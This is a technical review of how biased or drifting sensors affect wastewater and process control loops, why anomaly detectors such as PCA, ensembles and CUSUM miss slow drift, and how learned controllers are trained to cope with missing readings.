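1. A probe measures the ammonium that remains after treatment.
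2. An outer controller compares the reading with its set point and calculates how much oxygen the tanks should have.
3. Limits keep this oxygen set point within a permitted range.
4. An inner controller in each aerated zone adjusts the air until its own oxygen probe reads the requested value.

Samuelsson and colleagues simulated such a cascade on a model of Stockholm's Henriksdal plant, which serves the equivalent of 750,000 people. The ammonium set point was 1 mg/L, and the oxygen set point could range from 1.0 to 3.8 mg/L. The outer controller had a gain of −4, so an ammonium reading 0.5 mg/L above its set point immediately raised the oxygen set point by 2 mg/L. If the ammonium probe read 1 mg/L too high, the loop could settle only at a true ammonium level of zero. The controller would keep raising the oxygen set point, which would stay at or near its upper limit during peak loads.

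### Five sensors in 57 runs

The Henriksdal study covered bias in five sensors: one for ammonium, one for suspended solids and three for oxygen. Samuelsson and colleagues also varied how strongly the inflow and its concentrations changed over the day. Testing every combination of three levels for these seven factors would have required 2,187 simulations. They ran 57, using a standard design that leaves out extreme cases, such as all five sensors reading high at once. Each simulation covered 60 days at constant load and 120 days with daily variations, and they evaluated the last seven days.

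A regression then estimated each factor's average effect on two measures. Nitrification energy efficiency is the amount of ammonium treated per unit of aeration, with aeration measured by the oxygen transfer rate instead of electricity use. Nitrogen removal is the share of incoming nitrogen that the plant removes.

The abstract says that flow variations, an ammonium sensor reading 1 mg/L low and a solids sensor reading 500 mg/L low reduced energy efficiency by 7% to 25%. The body of the paper gives the opposite direction for both sensor errors. Efficiency fell by about 25% when the ammonium sensor read 1 mg/L *high* because, as explained above, the controller aerates heavily to try to bring ammonium close to zero. The conclusions also warn against ammonium and solids sensors that read high. The signs in the abstract are probably a mistake, and an operator who relied on them would guard against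 the wrong fault.

| Sensor error | What the controller does | Energy efficiency | Nitrogen removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonium reads 1 mg/L high | Aerates too much | About 25% lower | Lower |
| Ammonium reads 1 mg/L low | Aerates too little | About 9% higher, by the same regression | Lower |
| Solids read 500 mg/L low | Keeps more bacteria in the tanks | About 6% higher | About 2% higher |
| An oxygen probe reads 1 mg/L low | Over-aerates that zone | Lower | Lower |

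Too much air reduces nitrogen removal because the plant also needs tanks without oxygen, where bacteria turn nitrate into nitrogen gas. Pumps supply the nitrate by returning water from the end of the process, and if that water carries oxygen, the bacteria remove less nitrate. Too little air also reduces removal, because less ammonium becomes nitrate. In the simulations, removal was highest when the ammonium sensor read 0.5 mg/L low, which suggests that the set point of 1 mg/L was not the best for this plant.

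When several sensors had errors at once, the effects mostly added up. The main exception was when an ammonium sensor read high and the oxygen probe in the last aerated zone read low, which reduced nitrogen removal by more than the sum of the two separate effects. Larger daily variations in flow lowered efficiency but did not make sensor errors more harmful.

Samuelsson and colleagues estimate that an ammonium error of 1 mg/L lasting a full year would cost the plant as much as employing eight full-time instrument technicians. The 25% loss is also larger than the saving engineers expect from ammonium-based control compared with a fixed oxygen set point. A biased probe could therefore leave a plant worse off than it would be with a fixed set point.

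The modeled plant has sludge that settles well, no storms, and enough capacity to treat its ammonium load at 14 °C. In a colder or more heavily loaded plant, a sensor error that reduces aeration would probably do more damage than the table shows, and the plant could violate its permit while saving energy.

### What set-point limits can do

The ammonium controller studied by Samuelsson and colleagues could compensate for biased oxygen probes only while its output, the oxygen setpoint, was between its limits. They had at first expected it to compensate because an outer control loop can correct for a faulty sensor in an inner one. If an oxygen probe reads 1 mg/L low, setpoint limits of 1.0 and 3.8 mg/L become true limits of 2.0 and 4.8 mg/L. At night, when little ammonium arrives, the controller sets the minimum, and the oxygen concentration in the zone is twice what was intended.

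Narrower limits reduce this error but also weaken the response to peak loads. With a range of 1 to 2 mg/L, the same bias gives a true range of 2 to 3 mg/L. Samuelsson and colleagues suggest tightening only the limit that matters for the expected drift. If a probe tends to read low, engineers could lower the maximum to 1.5 mg/L, which keeps the true oxygen at or below 2.5 mg/L when the bias is 1 mg/L. With an optical probe that drifts upward, the same change would make an oxygen shortage worse. Engineers therefore need to know which way a probe drifts, and Samuelsson and colleagues argue that buyers should ask about this before choosing one.

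### A faulty nitrate sensor in Romania

*Fault detection and diagnosis of the wastewater nitrate and nitrite sensors* (Luca, Simon-Várhelyi and colleagues, 2025) examines the sensor in the loop that returns nitrate to the oxygen-free tanks. It uses a calibrated model of a plant in Cluj County, Romania, that serves about 414,000 people. A PI controller holds the combined nitrate and nitrite in the oxygen-free tank at 0.01 mg/L of nitrogen by changing the return flow rate. A second PI loop holds the oxygen in an aerated tank at 2 mg/L.

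After 139 fault-free days, they introduced one of five faults and left it in place for 20 days. They averaged the plant's performance over 28 days, so the figures may understate the effect if the last eight days were fault-free. The table gives the changes from normal operation, calculated from their results. The pollutant column combines solids, organic matter and nitrogen in the treated water.

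| Fault | Size | Energy for air and pumping | Pollutants discharged | Greenhouse gas emissions | Samples matched to the right fault type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | −0.0098 mg/L | +3.1% | −10.7% | +1.4% | 98% |
| Drift | Falls by 0.0075 mg/L, apparently per day | +9.7% | −11.5% | +3.8% | 98% |
| Gain error | Factor of 0.3 | +6.2% | +1.5% | +2.7% | 97% |
| Random error | Up to ±0.06 mg/L | +9.1% | +2.0% | +3.5% | 95% |
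| Stuck value | 0.01 mg/L | +10.6% | +2.1% | +4.1% | 98% |

The stuck sensor did the most harm to energy use and emissions. Because its reading equaled the set point, the controller made no further moves, as happened when the heated tank's thermometer stuck at 80 °C, and the return pumps kept the speed they had when the sensor stuck. Pumping energy rose by 82%. If all of this came from the return flow, the formula in the study implies about 270,000 extra cubic meters a day, nearly twice the plant's maximum inflow. The size of the effect probably depends on when the fault began, since the pumps would have been running at another speed at a quieter hour.

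Bias and drift that lowered the sensor reading made the treated water cleaner, because the controller returned more nitrate for the bacteria to remove. This also used more electricity. When Luca and colleagues reversed the sign of these faults, energy use fell and water quality deteriorated. An operator would therefore have to monitor both effluent quality and energy use to notice bias in either direction.

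The ranking of the fault types depends partly on the size chosen for each fault. After 20 days, the drift would have reached about 0.15 mg/L, 15 times the constant bias. All of these errors are small in absolute terms, and a real nitrate probe would probably have difficulty measuring a concentration as low as the 0.01 mg/L set point.

To detect the faults, Luca and colleagues trained a statistical model on 40 fault-free days. The model describes how 20 signals normally vary together and raises an alarm when a new sample departs from that pattern. It flagged 97.9% of the faulty samples across all five faults and raised no false alarms. It detected the bias and the stuck value within 1.5 hours but took 19.25 hours for the drift. By then the error had reached about 0.006 mg/L, more than half the set point.

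A second model identified the type of fault with 97.7% overall accuracy. It often confused the types during the first day and took 5.5 to 18 hours to settle on the right one. Luca and colleagues trained it on days 141 to 145 of the same simulated faults and tested it on day 140, so it had learned from faults of the size it had to recognize. The weather was also dry throughout. Rain changes many signals at once, so false alarms would probably be harder to avoid in a real plant.

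### Learned controllers for air and chemicals

The simulations of Henriksdal and the Romanian plant both use PI control, but researchers are now training neural networks for the same tasks. Aeration is an obvious target because it can account for more than half of a plant's electricity use (Adil and Vilanova, 2025). In *LSTM-Based Neural Network Controllers as Drop-In Replacements for PI Controllers*, Adil and Vilanova trained recurrent networks to imitate the nitrate and oxygen loops of a standard simulated plant. Each network receives the reading, the set point and its own previous action. The best version also receives the inflow.

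In simulated storms, this version reduced the accumulated absolute error of the oxygen loop by 68% compared with the original PI controller. Adil and Vilanova then used copies of the oxygen controller, without retraining, in two other tanks that normally receive a fixed amount of air. Their tests cover dry weather, rain and storms, the same three conditions as the training data.

A network that imitates a PI loop this closely will probably mask a biased probe as well. Its previous action is one of its inputs, so it can keep adjusting the air until the reading reaches the set point. The measured control error would still be very small. The inflow signal would not help, because it carries no information about the oxygen probe. Copying the controller to two more tanks also makes the plant depend on two more probes, each of which develops its own film.

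Chemical dosing differs because the policy may hardly react to its readings. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Dosing Optimization* (2026) trains policies to dose polyferric sulfate and polyacrylamide, which remove phosphorus and help solids settle. The policies learned on a neural-network model fitted to 227 mostly daily records from a plant in northern China, and never ran on the plant itself. The network explained only about a third of the variation in the treated water (mean R² of 0.34).

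One policy, trained with the soft actor-critic algorithm, met all the effluent limits in the simulated plant and cut chemical costs by 81% compared with dosing in proportion to the load. When the researchers raised five pollutants in the inflow by 50% to test robustness, the policy's compliance fell to 84%, against 78% for proportional dosing. Its chemical cost fell from 1.66 to 1.38 in the study's units, despite the extra pollution.

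The same test shows roughly what a sensor fault would do. If the plant's influent analyzers all read 50% too high, the policy would receive the same inputs as in the shock test and presumably dose 17% less, while proportional dosing would add 49% more than necessary. The policy would waste less, but it would also do little about a real surge. The researchers warn that the policy may overestimate how well low doses work, since the records may not include cases where low doses destabilized the plant.

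Some readings in those records are probably wrong. The dissolved oxygen values go up to 21.79 mg/L, but fresh water in contact with air holds at most about 14.6 mg/L, even at 0 °C. Oxygen is one of the policy's 15 inputs, so the network may have been unintentionally trained on readings from a faulty probe.

Two master's theses tested controllers under varying external conditions. Sacile (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence for Optimising Water Management and Control in Critical Infrastructures*, trained two reinforcement-learning agents to control aeration on a linear model, with data from the water company SUEZ. The agents used less energy than the baseline controller when energy prices and inflow varied. *Intelligent Control of Wastewater Treatment using Model Predictive Control & Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested its controller on a detailed plant simulator in dry, rainy and stormy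 weather.

The tests described for these four simulated systems vary the weather, the load or the price of energy, but don't include probe fouling. Other studies may have included it, particularly in drinking water treatment. Simethy and colleagues tested hidden readings on their wastewater simulator, but these are an imperfect substitute for fouling because a fouled probe sends wrong values with nothing to mark them as wrong.

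Learned control has also reached a full-scale plant. In *Optimization of denitrification carbon source, nitrification aeration and coagulants dosing*, Show, Guo and colleagues report using machine learning for all three tasks in municipal wastewater treatment. It is unclear how their system responds to probe fouling, which must occur in normal operation.

### Cleaning as a control measure

Cleaning a probe removes an error that tuning the controller cannot correct, so the cleaning schedule affects control as much as the tuning does. Samuelsson describes cleaning at a fixed interval of one or two weeks as common practice. For a tolerance of 0.3 mg/L, two weeks is too long for the optical probe in summer and unnecessarily short for the electrochemical probe in winter. In summer, many staff are also on vacation, and ammonium permits in Sweden can be stricter.

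Technicians with limited time should start with the sensors whose errors do the most harm, which at Henriksdal means the ammonium sensor. Among the oxygen probes there, the one in the first aerated zone had the largest effect on energy efficiency. Operators can also watch how long the oxygen set point stays at its maximum each day. Upward drift in the ammonium sensor lengthens that time during peak loads, so an increase is a reason to check the sensor, although a growing ammonium load would have the same effect.

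Reference samples have errors too. Samuelsson and colleagues give the laboratory's uncertainty for suspended solids as ±20%, or ±500 mg/L at the plant's normal concentration, and they based the size of the solids bias in their simulations on this figure. A technician who adjusts the sensor to match one sample could therefore introduce the error they studied. Averaging four samples would halve the uncertainty if their errors are independent. Oxygen probes are easier to check, because technicians can put them in water with no oxygen and in water saturated with air, where the correct readings are known.

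Automatic cleaning can also be used to test probes for faults. At Bromma, a burst of air cleaned the probes every two hours and briefly raised their oxygen readings. Samuelsson measured how quickly each reading rose. Fouling changed the optical probe's response once the probe's error exceeded about 1 mg/L, but it had no clear effect on the electrochemical probe's response at errors up to 0.8 mg/L. The test was better at revealing mechanical damage, since a pierced membrane often produced two peaks instead of one. In the last test period, a kinked hose cut off the air to the optical probe, which stopped both the cleaning and the test.

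Maintenance records can show how fast each probe drifts, if technicians note the reading just before and just after cleaning. A jump from 2 to 3 mg/L means the probe was reading about 1 mg/L low. Samuelsson recommends using data from these visits to define how a healthy sensor behaves, because plants rarely have other labeled examples. But such records can easily become unreliable. In his own experiment, substitute staff logged three cleanings by date only during the vacation period, and he could not tell whether they had cleaned only the reference probe or the test probe too.

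The controller also needs a signal when a technician is servicing a probe. An oxygen probe lifted out of the water reads close to saturation, about 10 mg/L at 14 °C, and a loop with a set point of 2 mg/L would cut the air supply. Before lifting the probe, the technician should put the loop on hold or, if the controller reads the instrument's status, set the instrument to function check.

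## Why do anomaly detectors miss slow drift?

An anomaly detector learns from healthy data what normal operation looks like and raises an alarm when new data differ from it by more than a set amount. A slowly drifting sensor changes very little from one sample to the next, and inside a control loop its reading may not change at all. Some detectors can still find the drift, but only by comparing the reading with something other than its own recent past.

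### Distance from the training data

The simplest detectors measure how far an input lies from the training data. The Mahalanobis distance does this for several signals at once:

D = (v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ)

where v is the list of current signals, μ is their average in the training data, and Σ is a table of how much they vary, separately and together. For a single reading, D is the squared number of standard deviations from the average. Suppose healthy readings on the heated tank have an average of 80 °C and a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, and the alarm limit is three standard deviations, or 1.5 °C. If another system kept the tank at a true 80 °C, a drift of 0.05 °C a day would reach the limit after 30 days. If the PI loop uses the drifting thermometer, the reading stays at 80 °C and the alarm never goes off.

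In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested eight detectors on a learned policy that lands a simulated spacecraft. They scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen faulty step a higher score than a healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. A detector based on the density of the training data scored 0.997 when they abruptly shifted the observations. They note that such detectors miss delayed observations, because an old state of the spacecraft is still a normal one. A drifting thermometer in a control loop can also look normal, because the loop holds its reading at the set point.

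### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which signals normally vary together. In the heated tank, the loop opens the valve whenever the feed water cools, so in healthy data the feed temperature d and the valve opening u always lie close to the line d + 1.2u = 80. PCA describes a new point with two numbers:

T² = Σ tⱼ²/λⱼ

SPE = ‖v − v̂‖²

Here tⱼ is the point's position along the j-th normal direction, λⱼ is the usual variance in that direction, and v̂ is the nearest point that the normal directions can describe. On the tank, T² measures how far the point has moved along the line, and SPE, the squared prediction error, measures how far it lies from the line.

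| Situation, with the reading at 80 °C | d | u | d + 1.2u | Statistic that reacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 20 °C | 50% | 80 | Neither |
| Feed water 3 °C colder | 17 °C | 52.5% | 80 | T², if the change is unusually large |
| Thermometer reads 3 °C low | 20 °C | 52.5% | 83 | SPE |
| Scale weakens the heating coil by 2.5% | 20 °C | 51.3% | 81.5 | SPE |

PCA can therefore find a masked bias, but only because its inputs include the valve opening and the feed temperature. The monitor of Vyas and Mercangöz similarly includes controller outputs. The last row shows a remaining weakness, which is that scale on the coil looks like a thermometer that reads 1.5 °C low.

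*Multi-PCA based Fault Detection Model Combined with Prior knowledge of HVAC* (2019) explains that sensor faults usually appear in SPE rather than T², and combines the two into one index because they sometimes give different results. Both statistics react slowly to drift because they square deviations. If an error of 3 °C is just enough to reach the SPE limit, an error of 0.3 °C raises SPE to only 1% of the limit.

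Combining many signals in a detector can hide a fault in one of them. Suppose a detector sums the squared errors of 40 independent signals, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The healthy sum averages 40, and a limit that only 1% of healthy samples exceed is about 64. A three-sigma error in one signal adds 9, raising the average to 49, well below the limit. A detector that checked only this signal would have a limit of 6.6 and would probably raise an alarm. Chahine and Noura use this dilution to explain why PCA did worse than their virtual sensors on the fan coil unit, where the bias disturbed only a few relationships.

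### Drift and bias in a fractionator

*An Embedded Fault Detection, Isolation, and Accommodation System* (Alhamad, Abubaker and colleagues, 2025) tested PCA under both PI control and MPC on the Shell heavy oil fractionator, a simulated refinery column that control researchers have used as a test problem since 1987. Each of three controlled variables had its own PCA model, which also took the three manipulated variables and two measured disturbances as inputs.

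The faults affected the measurement of the top product's quality and began at minute 900. The bias immediately added 0.5, the largest deviation the specification allows, while the drift climbed to 0.5 over 200 minutes. SPE flagged the bias after 5 minutes and the drift after 25, and T² flagged the drift after 29. The detection times were the same under both controllers. Drift took longer to detect than bias, as it did in the wastewater tests of Luca and colleagues.

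At minute 925, the drift had reached only about 0.06, an eighth of its final size, so the detector was quite sensitive. But a drift of 0.5 in 200 minutes is very fast compared with the fouling of a sample line. If the same drift took 60 days, it would reach 0.06 after about a week, and the detector would work equally well only if nothing else in the plant changed during that week. The simulated column is linear and does not age. Alhamad and colleagues found similar results after adding disturbances to the simulation, but they had to retrain the detector on data that included the disturbances, which they warn it would otherwise treat as faults.

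Alhamad and colleagues also set strict limits, at 95% confidence, so about 5% of healthy samples exceed them. With one sample a minute, that is about 72 false flags a day for each statistic. Raising the confidence level makes the detector less sensitive, because a 99% limit is higher than a 95% one, although they state the opposite.

### Why an ensemble agrees on a wrong value

Ensemble disagreement is a common way to estimate a model's uncertainty. Engineers train several models on different random samples of the same data and measure how far apart their predictions are. The predictions usually differ more where there was less data.

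Suppose the models are straight lines that predict the tank's next temperature from the current reading. Each is fitted to 1,000 records in which the readings had an average of 80 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C, and the predictions had random errors of 0.5 °C. The typical disagreement at a reading y is then

0.5 · √((1 + (y − 80)²)/1000)

which gives 0.016 °C at a reading of 80 °C, 0.05 °C at 83 °C and 0.16 °C at 90 °C. If the thermometer reads 3 °C low and the loop holds the reading at 80 °C, the ensemble receives its most familiar input and reports its lowest possible uncertainty, while the tank is 3 °C too hot. The formula depends on how much training data lay near the reading and contains nothing about whether the reading is true.

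Including the valve opening and feed temperature as inputs may help. The combination of 80 °C, 52.5% and 20 °C never occurred in healthy data, so the models may disagree about it. But they may also extrapolate in the same way and agree on a wrong answer. In Mittag and colleagues' tests, ensemble disagreement had an average AUROC of 0.72 across nine faults, compared with 0.87 for the best detector.

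### Prediction error

The best detector in those tests compares each new observation with a trained model's prediction. In process control, the difference is called a residual. The length of the prediction matters a great deal for drift. The heated tank closes 10% of the gap to its final temperature every six minutes, so a model that predicts six minutes ahead calculates

ŷ = 0.9y + 0.1(20 + 1.2u)

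If the reading has a bias b, the starting value y contains the bias, and 90% of it carries over into the prediction. The next reading contains the full bias, so the residual is only 0.1b. For a thermometer that reads 3 °C low, the residual is 0.3 °C.

| How the model predicts | Share of the bias in the residual | Residual for a bias of 3 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds ahead | 0.3% | 0.01 °C |
| 6 minutes ahead | 10% | 0.3 °C |
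| 1 hour ahead | 65% | 1.95 °C |
| From valve and feed temperature only | 100% | 3 °C |

A model that predicts one short step ahead can barely detect a constant sensor bias, and is only slightly better at detecting a slow drift. Longer predictions reveal the bias, but they also accumulate errors from everything the model leaves out, such as colder feed water.

Mittag and colleagues tested gradual drift in the spacecraft rather than in a sensor, increasingly exaggerating all its movements over 200 steps. Of the eight detectors, the prediction-error detector had the highest AUROC (0.869), but it took an average of 326 of the remaining 334 steps to raise an alarm, counting episodes without an alarm as 334. Its alarm limit was the highest score in a set of healthy data, and scores during the drift rarely exceeded it. A detector that used statistics from a moving window of data raised the alarm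 after 81 steps but had a lower AUROC (0.799). These results come from one simple simulated task with 20 episodes per fault.

### A cumulative-sum test

Adding up small errors over time is the standard way to detect a persistent one. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, calculates

Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + eₙ − k)

and raises an alarm when Cₙ exceeds a limit h. Here eₙ is the latest residual and k is an allowance that keeps ordinary noise from adding up. A second sum does the same for negative errors.

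On the heated tank, let e be the reading minus 20 + 1.2u, the temperature that the valve opening implies. With steady feed water, e equals the bias, whether or not a loop uses the thermometer. Suppose e has noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.5 °C and the test takes ten samples a day. A drift of 0.05 °C a day is then 0.01σ per sample. With an allowance of 0.5σ and a limit of 5σ, and leaving out the noise, the test runs as follows:

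1. For the first 50 samples, the error is no larger than the allowance, so the sum stays at zero.
2. After m more samples, the sum is 0.01σ · m(m + 1)/2.
3. At m = 31 the sum is 4.96σ, just below the limit. At m = 32 it is 5.28σ, and the alarm goes off.

The alarm therefore comes after 82 samples, or about eight days, when the thermometer is 0.41 °C off. Noise would usually trigger it slightly earlier, since a few high values in a row can push the sum over the limit. If a test instead checked each sample separately against a 3σ limit, the drift alone would take 300 samples to reach that limit.

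The test can also estimate the size of the error. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* divides the sum by the number of samples since the sum was last zero, then adds the allowance. Here the estimate is 5.28σ/32 + 0.5σ, or 0.67σ, while the true error is 0.82σ. The formula assumes a constant shift, so it underestimates an error that is still growing. Subtracting the estimate from the reading would remove about four-fifths of the error, and the rest would continue to grow.

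### A baseline that follows the drift

The test works because it compares each sample with a fixed baseline of zero. Plants change with the seasons and as equipment ages, so many monitoring programs use a recent average as the baseline. Suppose the baseline is an exponential moving average with a time constant of 20 samples, which moves a twentieth of the way toward each new value. If the error grows by 0.01σ per sample, the average's lag behind it settles at 20 × 0.01σ, or 0.2σ. This is below the allowance of 0.5σ, so the drift alone never triggers the alarm.

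After 60 days, the thermometer reads 3 °C (6σ) high, but the test still measures a deviation of only 0.2σ. Noise will occasionally set off an alarm, but no more often when the error is 6σ than when it is 1σ. With this baseline and allowance, only a drift faster than 0.025σ per sample can make the sum grow steadily. PCA models refitted to recent data absorb drift in a similar way.

When a technician then corrects the thermometer, the residual drops from 6σ to zero while the baseline is still near 5.8σ, so the sum for negative errors jumps to about 5.3σ and the alarm goes off at the first correct reading. *A Holistic Evaluation of Multivariate Statistical Process Monitoring* describes such sudden shifts as common when wastewater plants recalibrate a sensor. An operator might reasonably suspect the technician's work.

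A residual with a fixed baseline can find slow drift in recorded data. *Data-Driven Calibration and Reference-Free Drift Detection for Multi-Modal Sensor Systems* trained a model for each environmental sensor on healthy data to predict its value from the other sensors. When gradual drift was added to one sensor at a time, the residuals moved steadily away from zero, and both CUSUM and a related test based on a weighted average detected the shift. The other sensors stayed healthy in these tests, however, and the readings of two sensors that fouled together could still agree.

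### Delay against false alarms

A tighter alarm limit detects faults sooner but raises more false alarms. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the average number of samples before an alarm for the CUSUM described above and for a test that applies a 3σ limit to single samples.

| Constant error | CUSUM, allowance 0.5σ, limit 5σ | Single samples, limit 3σ |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 465 | 370 |
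| 0.5σ | 38 | 155 |
| 1σ | 10.4 | 43.9 |
| 3σ | 2.6 | 2.0 |

At ten samples a day, one false alarm in 465 samples means one every six or seven weeks for a single thermometer. A plant that monitored 200 tags this way would get about four false alarms a day, and operators would probably soon stop checking them.

Slow drift makes this tradeoff easier, because most of the delay comes from waiting for the error to exceed the allowance. The next table shows two other settings for the drift of 0.01σ per sample. The false-alarm figures in its last two rows come from a standard approximation.

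| Allowance | Limit | Samples between false alarms | Alarm after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 5σ | 465 | 82 samples |
| 0.5σ | 8σ | About 9,600 | 90 samples |
| 0.25σ | 8.4σ | About 460 | 66 samples |

Raising the limit from 5σ to 8σ cuts false alarms by a factor of about 20 and delays detection by less than a day. With 200 tags, the plant would then get one false alarm every five days. For a sudden error of 1σ, the same change would lengthen the delay from about 10 samples to about 16.

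How much a detection delay matters depends on the sampling rate. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a review of the theory, gives an example with a delay of 60 samples, which is two months if a plant samples daily and one second at 60 samples per second. Faster sampling helps less than this suggests, since successive readings often share an error from the same disturbance, such as a brief change in steam pressure. The run lengths in the tables assume independent errors, so false alarms come much more often when residuals are correlated or their average wanders. In Mittag and colleagues' tests, CUSUM had an average AUROC of 0.495, no better than chance.

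### Four robots with drifting sensors

In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, a preprint from March, Hong (2026) studied how fast a drift must be for detectors to catch it using a learned controller's own model. Hong trained policies for four simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant) and, for each robot, a neural network to predict the next observation. Three types of detector monitored the network's prediction error. After 300 steps without a fault, Hong added a growing offset to the velocity readings for up to 700 steps, testing 16 rates of growth.

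For each combination of robot and detector, the share of episodes with an alarm rose sharply from near 0% to near 100% around a threshold drift rate. Hong describes drift below this threshold as absorbed into normal variation. Changing the prediction model's size did not move the threshold, presumably because the detectors measured errors relative to the model's usual error.

The length of the test probably matters more than Hong's description suggests. The offset after t steps is εt, where ε is the drift rate. If a detector needs an offset of 0.7 before it fires, the slowest drift it can detect is 0.001 per step in a test of 700 steps and 0.0001 in a test of 7,000. Hong's main detector compares the error with a fixed baseline from before the drift, so a slower drift might well trigger it later. A process plant runs for months, so a drift that goes undetected for 700 samples might still be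 detected eventually.

Hopper, a robot with one leg, often fell before any alarm. At a drift rate of 0.05, it fell after an average of 25 steps, and no detector fired. Hong estimates that the detectors need about 50 steps of data after the drift begins. But Hopper is fragile and fell in about half of the episodes even with almost no drift. Walker2d showed the effect only mildly, and the other two robots did not show it. Walker2d also had false alarms in 12% to 44% of episodes, depending on the detector settings. Hong also tried CUSUM, which raised false alarms in more than 95% of episodes because the model's normal error changed as the robot moved.

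A heated tank tolerates sensor error much better than a one-legged robot, but engineers can compare the time to harm with the time to an alarm in the same way. If the product tolerates an error of 1 °C, a drift of 0.05 °C a day does harm after 20 days, and the CUSUM with a fixed baseline raises an alarm after eight days.

### Is periodic drift undetectable?

Hong also reports that no detector found a sinusoidal drift on any robot, and calls this a fundamental limit of monitoring by prediction error. The two kinds of drift in the experiment are

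linear: ε · t

sinusoidal: ε · sin(2π · 0.01 · t)

The linear offset grows to 700ε by the end of an episode, while the sinusoidal offset never exceeds ε. At ε = 0.01, these maximums are 7 and 0.01. Hong reports that at this setting the linear drift raised the power of HalfCheetah's prediction error to about 202 times its normal level, while the sinusoidal drift left it at 0.8 times. An offset 700 times smaller would be hard to detect whatever its shape.

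A fairer comparison uses the largest offset. The largest sinusoidal drift that Hong tested had ε = 0.5, so its offset reached 0.5.

| Robot | Detection threshold for linear drift | Offset after 700 steps at that threshold |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.0003–0.004 | 0.21–2.8 |
| Hopper | 0.007–0.012 | 4.9–8.4, if it stays upright |
| Walker2d | 0.0003–0.003 | 0.21–2.1 |
| Ant | 0.0001–0.001 | 0.07–0.7 |

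The sinusoidal test on Hopper is very weak evidence, because its offsets never came near those at which linear drift became detectable. On the other three robots, the most sensitive detectors caught some linear drifts that stayed below 0.5, so a periodic error may be somewhat harder to detect than a growing one of the same size. That evidence is weak too, because Ant's lowest threshold is the smallest drift rate in the experiment, which Hong also uses to measure false alarms. It is unclear, moreover, how the detection rate for sinusoidal drift on Walker2d could be indistinguishable from zero if detectors fired in at least 12% of its episodes with almost no drift.

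Hong attributes the result to cancellation, since the positive and negative halves of each cycle add up to zero. But the detectors monitor the squared prediction error, which is positive in both halves. A simpler explanation is that the offset was too small to detect. Testing sinusoidal offsets several hundred times larger would show which explanation is right.

Periodic errors occur in plants, for example when the sun warms an outdoor transmitter every afternoon. A detector trained on such data would treat the daily cycle as normal, so it would miss the error for a different reason.

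### Checks from outside the data

A detector with a fixed baseline raises an alarm for any slow change, while one with a moving baseline adapts to the change and raises no alarm. Neither can tell a drifting thermometer from scale on the heating coil. To distinguish them, engineers need information that the plant's normal data do not contain, which they can get by disturbing the process on purpose or by checking the instrument against a reference.

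Control engineers use the term "excitation" for a deliberate disturbance, such as opening the heated tank's valve by 5 points, which should raise the temperature by 6 °C. A stuck thermometer's reading would not change, and one with a gain of 0.95 would show a rise of only 5.7 °C. With noise of 0.5 °C, averaging 100 independent readings before and after the step would reveal the difference. But a thermometer with a bias of 3 °C would show a rise of exactly 6 °C, as a healthy one would, so a step test cannot detect bias, the most common result of drift. The test also moves the tank 6 °C away from its target while it runs.

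Excitation can reveal a bias if it brings the process to a state that engineers know from another source. If the steam valve stays closed long enough, the tank reaches the temperature of the feed water, and a tank thermometer that reads 3 °C low would show 17 °C when the feed thermometer shows 20 °C. A plant could do this only during a shutdown. Engineers can check analyzers for bias with samples of known composition.

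A reference check during normal operation loses less production. Suppose a technician checks the tank's thermometer against a portable one that is accurate to 0.3 °C and corrects any difference. If the tank's thermometer drifts by 0.05 °C a day, checks at most 14 days apart keep its error within 1 °C. Engineers can also use the check to decide whether to move the baseline. If the two thermometers agree but the residual is 1.5 °C off, the coil or another part of the plant has changed, and they can move the baseline once, on a recorded date, instead of letting it follow the data.

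The test can be more sensitive for a while after a repair, in case the repair did not work. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* describes starting both sums at half the limit instead of zero. This cuts the average delay for an error of 1σ from 10.4 to 6.4 samples, while the average time between false alarms falls only from 465 to 430 samples.

Scheduled checks work well only if the drift stays as slow as engineers expect. If the tank's thermometer started drifting 0.5 °C a day just after a check, its error could exceed 7 °C before the next check. The CUSUM with a fixed baseline would raise the alarm after 15 samples, or a day and a half, when the thermometer was off by 0.75 °C. Someone who knew the CUSUM's allowance could still deliberately keep an error below it.

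## Can a controller be trained to tolerate missing or wrong readings?

Training can prepare a controller for a missing reading much more easily than for a wrong one. A missing reading can carry a flag, an extra input that is 1 while the sensor works and 0 when it fails, and the controller can learn to act differently when the flag changes. A thermometer that reads 3 °C low sets no flag, so the controller has to use the same rule whether the reading is right or wrong. Most published experiments test flagged gaps, although status checks and anomaly detectors tend to miss bias and drift.

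### Training with gaps

In masked training, software hides some of the policy's inputs at random, usually by replacing them with zero and setting their flags to 0 to mark them as missing. After the usual scaling, zero stands for the average reading, so without a flag, a missing thermometer reading would look like a tank at its average temperature.

Suppose scale has reduced heat transfer from the heated tank's coil, and the straight-line policy with a gain of 2% per °C holds the tank at 78 °C with the valve at 54%. If the thermometer drops out and software fills in the average of 80 °C, the policy closes the valve to 50% and the tank cools to about 73.7 °C. A policy with a flag for missing readings and a memory of its last action could learn to leave the valve at 54%, as a PI loop does when its reading goes bad.

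In *Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies That Are Robust*, Peri, Pandit and colleagues tested masked training on Cassie, a real two-legged robot. They switched off angle sensors in its shins and tarsi (the joints below the shins) and commanded it to walk 8 feet at 0.25 meters per second, which should take about 9.7 seconds. The ordinary policy received zeros in place of the missing readings.

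| Failed sensors | Ordinary policy | Masked policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.96 s | 10.07 s |
| Left shin | Falls | 9.25 s |
| Right shin | Falls | 9.21 s |
| Left tarsus | 12 s | 7.75 s |
| Right tarsus | 13 s | 8.11 s |
| Both shins | Falls | 8.73 s |
| All four | Falls | 7.65 s |

The masked policy never fell. It was two seconds slower than the ordinary policy when all sensors worked, but this is weak evidence of worse performance, because the ordinary policy walked faster than commanded. Each figure is the average of only two trials.

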